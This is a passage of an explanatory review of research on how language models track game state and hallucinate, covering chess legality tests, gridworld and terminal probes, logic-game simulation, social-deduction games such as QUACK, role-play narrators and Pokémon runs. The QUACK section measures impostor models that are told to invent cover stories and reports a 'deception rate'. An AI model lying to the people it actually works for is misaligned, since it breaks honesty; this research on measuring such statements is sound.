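Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models with a different design, LLaMA, and got similar results. However, many of the original models became very unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, while some of the LLaMA models kept playing legally. Failures past move 150 may therefore have more to do with how the original design numbers its inputs than with chess.

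But the LLaMA models were the same size as the originals, so the replication didn't test the effect of scale. The small models have only seen lists of moves and must answer at once. A large general model has probably read the rules in words and can work through a position in writing before it moves, but chess is a small part of what it has learned.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested large models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, on three kinds of chess positions, with 500 of each. The familiar positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones come from ten random moves by each player. The least familiar have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares, subject to a few basic constraints. The prompt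 described the whole position, so the models didn't have to remember any moves.

Every model proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. The small models showed the same pattern, and losing track of the game can't explain it here because the models were given the current position. However, Pleiss and colleagues ran the Gemini and Claude models only at their lowest reasoning settings, and found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's play. They also didn't search for each model's weak spots. So we know that large models rely on familiarity when they answer quickly, but we don't know whether an attacker could make one fail in nearly every game if it reasoned at length.

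### Which questions models get wrong

*HalluWorld* asks models direct questions about three kinds of world. Liu and colleagues call these questions probes, but they are not the classifiers of that name that read a model's internal activity. There are 839 questions about gridworlds, which are small maps of squares with doors, fires, floods and pressure plates. Another 350 are about chess puzzle positions, usually altered by 14 random legal moves to make them unfamiliar. Another 529 are about long logs of an AI agent's work in a Linux terminal.

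The questions fall into five categories. Perceptual questions are about the current observation, and memory questions require the model to track information across several observations. Causal questions are about what an action would do. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that the evidence doesn't settle the answer, for instance when the question is about a room the agent never entered. Chess has no uncertainty questions because the whole board is visible. Compound questions require combining several pieces of evidence.

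These are the error rates for two of the stronger models, both with extended thinking, meaning that they could write out reasoning before answering:

| Category | GPT-5.5: gridworld | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: terminal | Claude Opus 4.6: gridworld | Claude Opus 4.6: chess | Claude Opus 4.6: terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
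| Causal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | none asked | 23.1% | 3.4% | none asked | 39.4% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes about the current state of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 got more than a fifth of the perceptual questions in chess wrong. Those questions require more than reading the board, since the model must also work out whether one piece can capture another or whether a piece is defended.

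Predicting what happens next was much harder in the gridworlds than in chess. Familiarity could explain this for GPT-5.5, since chess is very common in training data, while the gridworlds' floods and pressure plates follow rules made up for the purpose. It doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on causal questions in chess than in the gridworlds. Models also differed a great deal on particular levels. On a level about which squares will still be passable after a flood has spread, Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time.

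Some errors came from relying too heavily on text. In one gridworld level, objects drift down a river, and models repeated the outdated positions on a notice board instead of working out the new ones. On one causal level, even a correct notice raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0%. In chess, when Liu and colleagues showed the correct board along with a one-line description that swapped the positions of two pieces, GPT-5.5's overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%.

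Extended thinking didn't always reduce errors. It cut GPT-5.5's error rate in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on causal questions in the gridworlds from 20.1% to 25.2%. The comparison is uneven because models without extended thinking generally had only 256 tokens (short pieces of text) for their answer, while those with it had about 16,000 more for reasoning. Some of the improvement in chess may come from having room to work out the position.

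Even GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 23.1% of the uncertainty questions about the terminal, but the terminal results need more caution than the rest. A language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the questions from records of the computer's files and also rated whether each one had a clear answer. A chess engine can prove that a move is illegal, but deciding whether 50,000 characters of log are enough to settle a question is partly a matter of judgement.

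### Rules supplied with the question

General Game Playing is a research field in which programs must play unfamiliar games using only the rules, written in a formal logic language. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models the rules of 35 such games and compared their answers with the output of an exact simulator. The games included chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained every required fact and nothing else.

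| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state after a move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal action | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five specified steps | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal steps and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

All four models are now old, and their scores matter less than the differences between tasks. Listing every legal action was harder than applying a given one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect list in only 15% of positions, though its lists overlapped with the correct ones by 78% on average. A model with that record could still play many legal moves in a row. Listing is a harder test than play because it also shows which legal moves the model overlooks and which illegal moves it would allow but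 doesn't happen to choose.

Models made more errors as the sequences got longer, and for the two Gemini models the share of fully correct answers fell roughly in a straight line. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each step right, it would get five in a row right 80% of the time. It actually did so 73.4% of the time, though it also had to work out the starting position, which the next-state task supplied. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1%, better than the 41% that the same calculation predicts. This can happen when a model's errors are concentrated in a few games, since extra steps add few errors in the games it already handles well.

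Some failures on the longer task were probably formatting errors rather than failures to follow the game. In *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success fell from 95% on single steps to 30% on five. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the fall to the game's complex interactions. But the average overlap with the correct state was also 30%, so every answer must have scored either 100% or zero. Answers that the grader couldn't parse scored zero, and the paper mentions elsewhere that Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly got the syntax wrong in this game while identifying all the relevant facts. Misplaced brackets are therefore the most likely cause of the fall, especially since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% on the same task.

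In a game called *farmers*, the author seems to have left out two rules, under which players who buy or grow one commodity lose any other kind they were holding. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes. Yet when the Gemini models simulated the game, they applied the missing rules without saying so and got the state wrong. This counts as an error because the reference world is the rules as written, though a human player might well do the same and be right about what the author meant. A model that fills in likely rules will also go wrong when somebody changes a rule on purpose.

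### Disguising the names

When a rule mentions a "rook", a model may use information about rooks from its training data as well as the rule itself. To measure how much this helps, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in each game with numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated dictionary words such as "chair", or random strings of letters and digits, leaving the game's logic unchanged. A model that used only the rules would perform equally well with any of these names.

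| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the state after five specified steps. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which is defensible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still got more than half of the states exactly right with the names disguised, so it can't have been relying only on familiar words. But the loss wasn't mild for GPT-OSS 120B, which lost at least three quarters of its successes. GPT-OSS appeared to be about half as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at following a game with the original names, but could hardly follow one at all when dictionary words replaced them.

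Disguised rules are also harder to read, so the loss doesn't measure memorisation alone. Even a careful person could easily mix up numbered placeholders such as "term14" and "term41". Świechowski and colleagues suspect that this is why random strings gave Gemini 2.5 Pro less trouble than placeholders did. Dictionary words were the hardest disguise for all four models, probably because their ordinary meanings interfere with the rules. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders also widened with the length of the sequence, from 8.9 percentage points after one step to 18.1 after ten. Results for single games are noisier. In checkers, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 65% to 90% with placeholders.

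### Grading the choice among legal moves

A model can know the rules perfectly and play terribly. To measure how well models choose, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had the engine Stockfish evaluate positions before and after a model's moves. Stockfish gives a player's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. For an advantage of *c* centipawns, a formula from Lichess then estimates the chance of winning as

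100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*)) per cent.

A move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points is a blunder. A smaller drop is a mistake if it is at least 20 points and an inaccuracy if it is at least 10. Losing a rook, worth about 500 centipawns, is a blunder in an even game because it cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 14%. For a player who is 1,000 centipawns ahead, the same loss is an inaccuracy, since the chance falls only from about 98% to 86%.

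GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and chose Stockfish's top-rated move on 4.1%. At medium effort, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, blundered on 4.2% and chose the top-rated move on 19.5%. These models are dated, and their rates aren't strictly comparable because they reached different positions in their games, but that difference can't explain all of the gap. The rates also give a fuller picture than wins would, because they show that most of o4-mini's moves were acceptable even when they weren't Stockfish's top choice.

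In the standard version of *LLM Chess*, models can ask for a list of legal moves, which separates judgement from knowledge of the rules. Without the list, Grok 3 Mini's score against an opponent that moved at random fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, counting a draw as half a win. o4-mini's score fell from 95.0% to 86.7%, but each figure comes from only 30 games, so the drop could be chance. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) instead separates the two skills in its scoring. It reports how often a model's move is legal and where each legal move falls in a chess engine's ranking, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

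*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to track how models' positions improve or worsen during a game. The models get no list of legal moves and lose if they fail to produce a legal one after three retries. Among models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rating, 1,325, and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. By Stockfish's estimate, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the gap between them widened in the middle of the game. That fits the finding that models do best in familiar positions, although small early errors can also take time to affect the estimate.

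Engine grades are still a different kind of evidence from legality checks. A program can use the rules to certify that a model's move is legal or that its account of the board is correct. The best move is the one that perfect play would choose, and nobody has computed perfect play for chess, so Stockfish's grades are estimates that vary with its version and how far ahead it searches. They are very good estimates, far better than the judgement of the language models it grades, but evaluators have them only because people have worked on chess engines for decades. A simulator for one of the 35 logic games can check every state that a model predicts, but it doesn't evaluate moves.

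Evaluators can choose positions where the single best move is easier to identify. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions in which Stockfish finds one best move, and it leaves out most positions where the answer is an obvious capture. The puzzles are hard even for experienced human players, the top two of whom, out of five tested, each solved 75% of a sample. This selection restores an answer key but excludes positions where several moves are about equally good.

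The same limit applies when a model explains a move. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) splits chess commentary into single claims and, where a program can decide them, checks them with an engine or a record of the board. A program can check whether a bishop attacks a rook or whether White is a pawn ahead, but it may not be able to check whether White's plan is too slow. In that case, the evaluation has to use another language model to judge the claim.

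## Checking what players say against the record of play

A computer that runs a game like Werewolf can keep a complete event log, from which anyone can reconstruct any moment of play. Players constantly make claims about things in that log, such as where they were, whom they met and what they were doing. An evaluator can check these claims to measure how accurately a player describes the game. This is useful because it doesn't require deciding which speech or vote was best, and no engine can grade an accusation in Werewolf the way Stockfish grades a chess move.

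### From a speech to a verdict

Suppose a player says, "I fixed the wiring in Electrical, and I saw Bob in Storage just before the alarm. I think he did it." A language model splits this into three claims: the player did a task in Electrical, the player saw Bob in Storage, and the player suspects Bob. A program then converts "just before the alarm" into a range of game time and looks it up in the log. The sighting is true if both players were in Storage during that time, and false if Bob was somewhere else. If the player had added that Bob looked nervous, the program would mark that claim unverifiable, because the log doesn't record moods.

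*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a game around this procedure. Six models move around a ship with ten rooms. Five are crew members with tasks to do in particular rooms, and the sixth is an impostor who can kill a crew member in the same room. Each model gets a map that hides the other players, a picture of its current room, a text summary, and a running memory of where it has been and whom it has met. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the players speak in turn and then vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing all its tasks, ejecting the impostor or surviving until time runs out. The impostor wins when only one crew member is left.

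Yuan and colleagues measure three tiers of performance: how games end, how players behave (for example, how much of their time they spend on tasks), and whether their statements match the log. To check the statements, GPT-5.5 extracts the claims and ordinary code compares them with the log. The code labels each claim true, false, unverifiable, "wrong room" or "near miss". "Wrong room" means the claim gives the right activity but the wrong place, and "near miss" covers claims like "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there only briefly.

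In one game, a crew member reported seeing another player, Diana, alive in the security room at ticks 2 and 3 (a tick is the game's unit of time). According to the log, Diana was already dead. Yuan and colleagues call such errors spatial hallucinations. The spatial hallucination rate is the share of a crew's location and sighting claims that the code marks "false" or "wrong room", excluding claims that can't be judged from the log. A player who makes only vague statements can therefore get a low rate while knowing very little.

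### The crew that won most often

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran 30 games for each of the nine pairings of crew model and impostor model, or 270 in total, so each model played the crew in 90 games.

| Crew | Games won | False spatial claims | True claims of all kinds | Unsupported accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 16.4% | 79.2% | 12.1% |
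| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.4% | 11.5% | 69.6% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.1% | 17.3% | 81.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5's crew won most often, but about one in six of its checkable claims about locations and sightings was false. Claude Opus 4.7's crew won less often but made false claims at a lower rate. Players had a record of their own movements in memory, so missing information can't explain their mistakes about where they had been. When GPT-5.5 played both sides, 17.4% of the crew's spatial claims were false without images, compared with 12.4% with images, so misread pictures aren't the main cause either.

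The comparison between the two crews is less certain than the table suggests. The 95% confidence intervals for their win rates overlap widely, at 73% to 88% for GPT-5.5 and 67% to 82% for Claude. Claude's crew also had both the fewest false spatial claims and the fewest true claims overall, which is odd. Activity claims could explain this, because they count only towards the overall figure. The averaging could also explain it, because the published rates are averages over games, and games with no checkable claims seem to have counted as zero.

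When Claude played both sides, 38.8% of the impostor's checkable claims were reported as true and 11.2% as false. There were no near misses, so the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 50%. They did add up to 100% when Claude's impostor faced GPT-5.5's crew. The most likely explanation is that the impostor made no checkable claims in half of the all-Claude games, and that those games counted as zero in both averages. If the crews' figures were calculated in the same way, the reported rate of false claims for Claude's crew is too low. Against GPT-5.5's impostor, where Claude's figures show little sign of the problem, the two crews had almost the same rate of false claims, 12.6% for Claude and 12.4% for GPT-5.5.

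So it isn't clear that Claude's crew was more accurate. But a crew can win four games in five while making many false statements about the game, and those statements can't be detected from its win rate.

### How far to trust the checker

A person checked 200 random claims and found that both the extraction and the verdict were right for 199 of them. The reviewer also listed all 223 claims in another 20 random speeches, and GPT-5.5 had extracted 220 of them.

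Even so, the measured rate depends heavily on which model extracts the claims. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 repeat the extraction for the 30 games in which GPT-5.5 played both sides. The games and the checking code stayed the same, but the rate of false spatial claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%. This nine-point rise is nearly twice the gap between the GPT-5.5 and Claude crews.

Claude also extracted 71.6 claims per game, 19% more than GPT-5.5's 60.4. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-5.5 misses only about 1% of claims, unless Claude splits sentences more finely or counts remarks that the human reviewer ignored. How an extractor records times could also matter, since a sighting reported "around tick 5" may be true at tick 4 and false at tick 5. It is safe to conclude that these models often misstate where they were and whom they saw, but GPT-5.5's true rate of misstatements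 could be closer to 12% or to 21%.

### What an accusation rests on

An accusation can be correct by luck, so Yuan and colleagues record the evidence behind it separately from whether it named the impostor. Across all games, 45.0% of accusations rested on direct observation, 43.4% on testimony and 11.5% on neither. These shares barely changed when Claude did the extraction, so they are more reliable than the rate of false spatial claims.

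The categories are rough, though. An accusation counts as testimony-derived if another player named the same suspect earlier in the meeting, even without good reason. It counts as directly observed if the accuser called the meeting. Some "unsupported" accusations, meanwhile, may be sensible. In the paper's example, a crew member who had seen nobody suspected Bob because of his route and timing, which a human player might call detective work.

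Across the nine pairings, between 29.6% and 53.8% of accusations named the impostor. With five players alive, a crew member who picked one of the other four at random would be right 25% of the time. The models did better than chance, but a correct accusation is still weak evidence that the accuser had worked out who the impostor was.

Researchers can use the same kind of log to check actions. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) studies a game like Werewolf in which one player, the witch, can poison another. When explicit estimates of the other players' roles were switched on, witches attempted fewer poisonings over 200 games and poisoned fewer innocent players, but just as many werewolves. Poisoning an innocent player, like any other bad move, is a hallucination only if it comes with a false claim, for instance if the witch justifies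 it by citing a vote that never happened.

### Lies and honest mistakes

Yuan and colleagues count false spatial claims as hallucinations only when crew members make them. Crew members win by pooling accurate information, and the prompt tells them to provide it, so their false statements are probably mistakes. The prompt tells the impostor to invent a cover story, so a false statement from the impostor may be a lie, as in Werewolf.

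But impostors can also lose track of the game. Yuan and colleagues report a deception rate of 22.1%, which is the share of impostors' checkable claims that were false. Crew members, who had no reason to lie, got 15.1% of their spatial claims wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different kinds of claims. But if impostors make honest mistakes about as often as crew members do, many of their supposed lies are probably mistakes. An evaluator could tell lies from mistakes by asking the impostor privately where it had been before the meeting began.

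A crew member's false statement isn't always their own error. If the impostor falsely says that Bob was in Storage and a crew member believes and repeats it, both statements conflict with the log. The crew member was wrong about the game but may have followed the conversation correctly.

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that the impostors lied crudely, because only 1.3% of their deceptive claims were near misses. However, only claims about how long something lasted could be classed as near misses. Naming a believable but wrong room didn't count, so the low figure is weak evidence of how convincing the lies were.

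### When the model runs the game

A model that runs a game has to keep the record of play as well as narrate the game. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, February 2025) tested this with models that are now old. Its role-playing games have numerical variables, such as how much a character trusts the player, and events that depend on them. Suppose an event called "open the vault" requires a trust level of at least 50 and adds 10 to the player's evidence. In each round, the model lists the events that take place, narrates the scene and gives the new value of every variable. A program can then check whether trust had reached 50 and whether the evidence rose by 10.

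The program can't check the narration, so another language model, GPT-4o, rated it for interest and for consistency with a list of facts about the main character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the highest rating for interest and scored 0.991 out of 1 for consistency, but only 11.3% of its rounds were free of errors in the game's mechanics. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental had the best record on mechanics, with 76.5% of rounds free of errors, but the lowest consistency score, 0.885. Someone reading only the stories would have had no reason to suspect that Claude's records were worse than Gemini's.

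A single mistake fails a round, so the share of error-free rounds doesn't show what went wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of errors about which events could happen and how they turned out, at 6.2%, but the highest rate of errors in updating variables, at 30.8%. This seems to be another case of a model understanding one part of a task better than another.

The consistency score is weaker evidence than the program's checks. Human raters agreed poorly with the judge, and the score ignores any fact that the narration neither supports nor contradicts, so a narrator can score well by saying little about the character. Neither the program nor the judge checked whether the story matched the variables, so both could miss a model that describes the vault opening while its own records list it as shut.

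### A suspect who sticks to the story

Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, kept the record of play outside the model. In their game, the player questions a kidnapping suspect, Adrian Gale, by typing whatever they like. The authored story is stored as a tree of facts and lies, each marked as discovered or undiscovered, and some branches stay closed until the player uncovers the ones above them.

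The system uses three copies of Llama 3.1 70B. The first reads the player's question and picks the most relevant statement that the tree currently allows. The second writes the suspect's reply around that statement. The third checks whether the reply conveyed the statement, and if so, the software marks the statement as discovered. In the comparison version, a single copy gets a full description of a slightly different story and improvises the replies.

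A suspect is supposed to lie, so Rahmati and Zhao don't count every falsehood as a hallucination. They count replies that contradict the authored story, break its logic or send the player after clues that don't exist. They also count replies that are garbled or drop the character. They don't count harmless inventions, such as a childhood memory.

Thirty-three people played each version for 20 minutes. Critical hallucinations appeared in 17.80% of replies in the improvised version and 6.27% in the version with the tree. Most of the improvement came from a drop in false alibis that weren't in the story, from about 88 to 13. In the improvised version, for example, the suspect claimed to have visited a 24-hour depot around midnight, but the game had no depot for the player to investigate.

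The improvement is evidence that the constraint worked, but poor evidence that the model understood the story any better. The model was the same in both versions, but with the tree it no longer had to invent an alibi that fitted everything else, because the software supplied the statement to make. If the author changed the alibi, the suspect would probably give the new one correctly, but the software would be doing most of the adapting, so this success would be weaker evidence of understanding than it normally is. It is fairer to credit the whole system, rather than the model, with keeping track of the story. The model still needs some understanding to match a player's question to the right part of the tree.

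The remaining errors support this reading. Cases where the suspect went along with a player's invention rose from about two to seven. In one, the player typed that they were Rachel, the kidnapped woman, and the suspect replied that she was standing in front of him. The tree could supply facts about the case, but the model still had to recognise that a detective in an interrogation room was bluffing. The tree also caused a new kind of mistake. When the software chose a fact that didn't fit the conversation, the model sometimes pretended that the detective had brought it up first.

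Ten of the 33 players got a confession from the improvising suspect, and none got one with the tree. The software's design largely explains this result. It withheld the confession until the player had completed four phases, and nobody found more than three contradictions in the time allowed.

It is also uncertain how much of the drop in hallucinations came from the three-model design. Only the version with the tree displayed a board of clues, and Rahmati and Zhao think the board may have encouraged players to investigate instead of trying to trick the suspect. They didn't test the board and the three-model design separately.

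### False beliefs in a player's own notes

In a long game played alone, a model makes many of its claims in notes and summaries that it writes for itself and reads back later, because it can hold only so much text at once. These notes are useful evidence because the model has no obvious reason to lie in them. A false note can also do more damage than a false statement in a meeting, since the model keeps acting on it.

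*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue* in a harness built by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. At one point, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which the original game doesn't contain. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea or trying to hand it over. It had the wrong reference world, because the guard wants tea only in the remakes and Gemini was playing the original.

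The report calls a severe form of this problem "context poisoning". False information about the game got into the model's goals and summaries, and because the model kept rereading it in several places, the error could take a very long time to undo. Every 25 turns, the harness had another copy of Gemini review the play and try to point out hallucinations, but this reviewer caused some of the fixations. For a second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. The model then avoided several of the earlier hallucinations, though it may also have lost some useful knowledge.

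Gemini finished the game anyway. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025) puts the original run at 813 hours and 106,505 reasoning steps. Someone who knew only that the model won couldn't tell how much of that time it had spent on things that didn't exist.

*Belief Memory* (2026) suggests one way such beliefs survive. An agent acts on a stored conclusion, and its actions produce observations that seem to confirm it. For instance, a player who has noted that a door is locked will stop trying it, so nothing contradicts the note. The paper proposes storing several possible explanations with their probabilities, so that the agent can return to an alternative when new evidence arrives.

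Evaluators can check an agent's notes against a log much as they check speeches. *KEEPER* (2026) does this for a single recorded run, following an agent's claims about its location and the contents of a pot. At each update, it classes each claim as matching the recorded state, contradicting it, too vague to judge, or missing from the notes. A false claim persists if it carries over from one update to the next, and recurs if it returns after the agent has written the correct version. A claim that disappears doesn't count as corrected, because the agent may not have learned anything. Counting persistent errors over many games would be a better measure of a model's grasp of the game than finishing time, but *KEEPER* applies the categories only to this one run.

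Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* are a useful later comparison. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post by Julian Bradshaw and a friend, Claude Opus 4.5 was convinced that items lying on the ground were worthless. It then spent weeks searching a large office building for a key card that was lying on the ground. The search took about 50,000 steps, more than its whole run up to that point. The model also often failed to see the card, so the false belief wasn't the only cause. According to the earlier post about Opus 4.5, one wrong assumption in a note could ruin progress for days, but a good note could bring the model's play close to human level.

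Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It was better at noticing when it was stuck, and it could see the floor switches that Opus 4.5 had missed. But its harness had also changed, letting it zoom in on the screen, save screenshots for reference and press more buttons at a time. The win may therefore not be due to better tracking alone, and the post doesn't report how many of the model's notes were false.

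Accurate notes can also mislead an evaluator, because the model may have remembered the facts instead of learning them from the game. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (qingze, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 played *Pokémon FireRed* with only screenshots and its own notes. The prompt told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games, but 141 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, its notes already recorded which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect.

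That note would count as correct if checked against the finished game. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that the history available when an agent writes a memory should support it. The note about the parcel fails this standard because nothing in the game so far had mentioned the errand. It most likely came from what the model had read about Pokémon in training, as Gemini's belief about the tea did, but this time the note matched the game.

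In an earlier run, qingze saw the opposite problem with a much smaller model. The model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction, and it relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The prompt that Fable 5 later received includes a warning that notes are past guesses and that a note about being stuck should be tested again.

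## Asking the model to state the rule it is using

A player's speeches and notes are mostly about particular facts, such as who was in Storage or which way was blocked. A model can get all of these facts right while following a rule that will fail on the next level. To check for this, an evaluator can ask for the rule along with the answer and mark the two separately.

If the model answers correctly and states the intended rule, that is good evidence that it understands the task. A right answer with some other rule suggests luck or a shortcut. A wrong answer with the intended rule suggests that the model knew what to do but made a mistake in doing it. If both are wrong, there is no sign of understanding, although the model may have learned something it can't put into words. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of right answer or the two kinds of wrong answer.

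### Puzzles that several rules fit

Beger and colleagues graded rules and answers separately on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Only one final grid is correct, but more than one rule may fit the examples.

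The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. The models saw each puzzle either as an image or as text, with each colour written as a digit from 0 to 9. Researchers then read the stated rules and sorted them into three classes: those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the examples. When four raters independently classified 192 of the rules, any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

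In one puzzle, the input is a row of cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and take the one with the second-smallest code number, or the only one if there is just one. The rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer.

Some invented rows show how that can happen. In the row 5 5 3 8 8, the rarest colour is 3, which is also in the middle. In the row 1 4 6, every colour appears once, and the second smallest number is 4, also in the middle. Swapping the first two colours gives 4 1 6, where the middle colour is 1 but Claude's rule still gives 4. Someone who understood the puzzle would still answer correctly after the swap.

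The table shows each combination as a share of all 480 puzzles, calculated from the paper's percentages. The models could run Python code and had a medium reasoning budget. "Other rule" covers narrow rules that fit the examples and any rules that don't fit them.

| Model and input | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule | Rule missing or unclear |
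|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 55.0% | 20.6% | 2.3% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 44.2% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 25.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 43.8% | 16.7% | 2.3% | 35.8% | 1.5% |
| o3, images | 20.4% | 8.8% | 19.6% | 45.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 4.0% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 69.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 4.6% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 72.5% | 2.7% |

On text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only 57.3% of the puzzles, so accuracy overstated how often it had found the concept. The same was true of Gemini, at 60.4% and 46.0%, but not of Claude, at 55.0% and 57.5%. o3's accuracy was about 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often.

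On images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. Gemini got only 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles. Many of the failures came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid size wrong.

The comparison with people is less complete. Participants in an earlier study, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their correct grids came with a narrow or wrong rule, compared with 27% for o3 and Gemini and 19% for Claude on text. Nearly a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, and leaving those out raises their figure to about 9%. The earlier study also collected no rules for wrong grids. Part of the difference may come from the format, because people who see colours can't use shortcuts based on the numbers that stand for them in the text version. Beger and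 colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on that version, but point out that others had taken high scores on this kind of text as proof of humanlike abstraction.

They also ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the better-known benchmark that ConceptARC resembles. Replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" cut its accuracy from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The symbols may be harder to read, but we would also expect this drop if the model had been relying partly on the numbers.

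### Defining a concept and failing to use it

The opposite failure is to state a rule correctly and then not follow it. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly only facades.

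Their argument starts from why exams work for people. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define a haiku wrongly and write haikus with the same mistake. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them.

To make this precise, Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string, such as a definition or a poem, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which

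if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

It follows that a keystone is a valid test for models if they can misunderstand the concept only in the ways people can. The paper also says that such tests are valid *only* if this holds, which is too strong, because a test might happen to detect a misunderstanding that no person has. The safer conclusion is that a test's success with people doesn't guarantee that it works for models.

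To see how often models fail in this way, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write new ones under constraints and edit existing ones. Models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that 1 means no better than chance.

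### How much the potemkin results show

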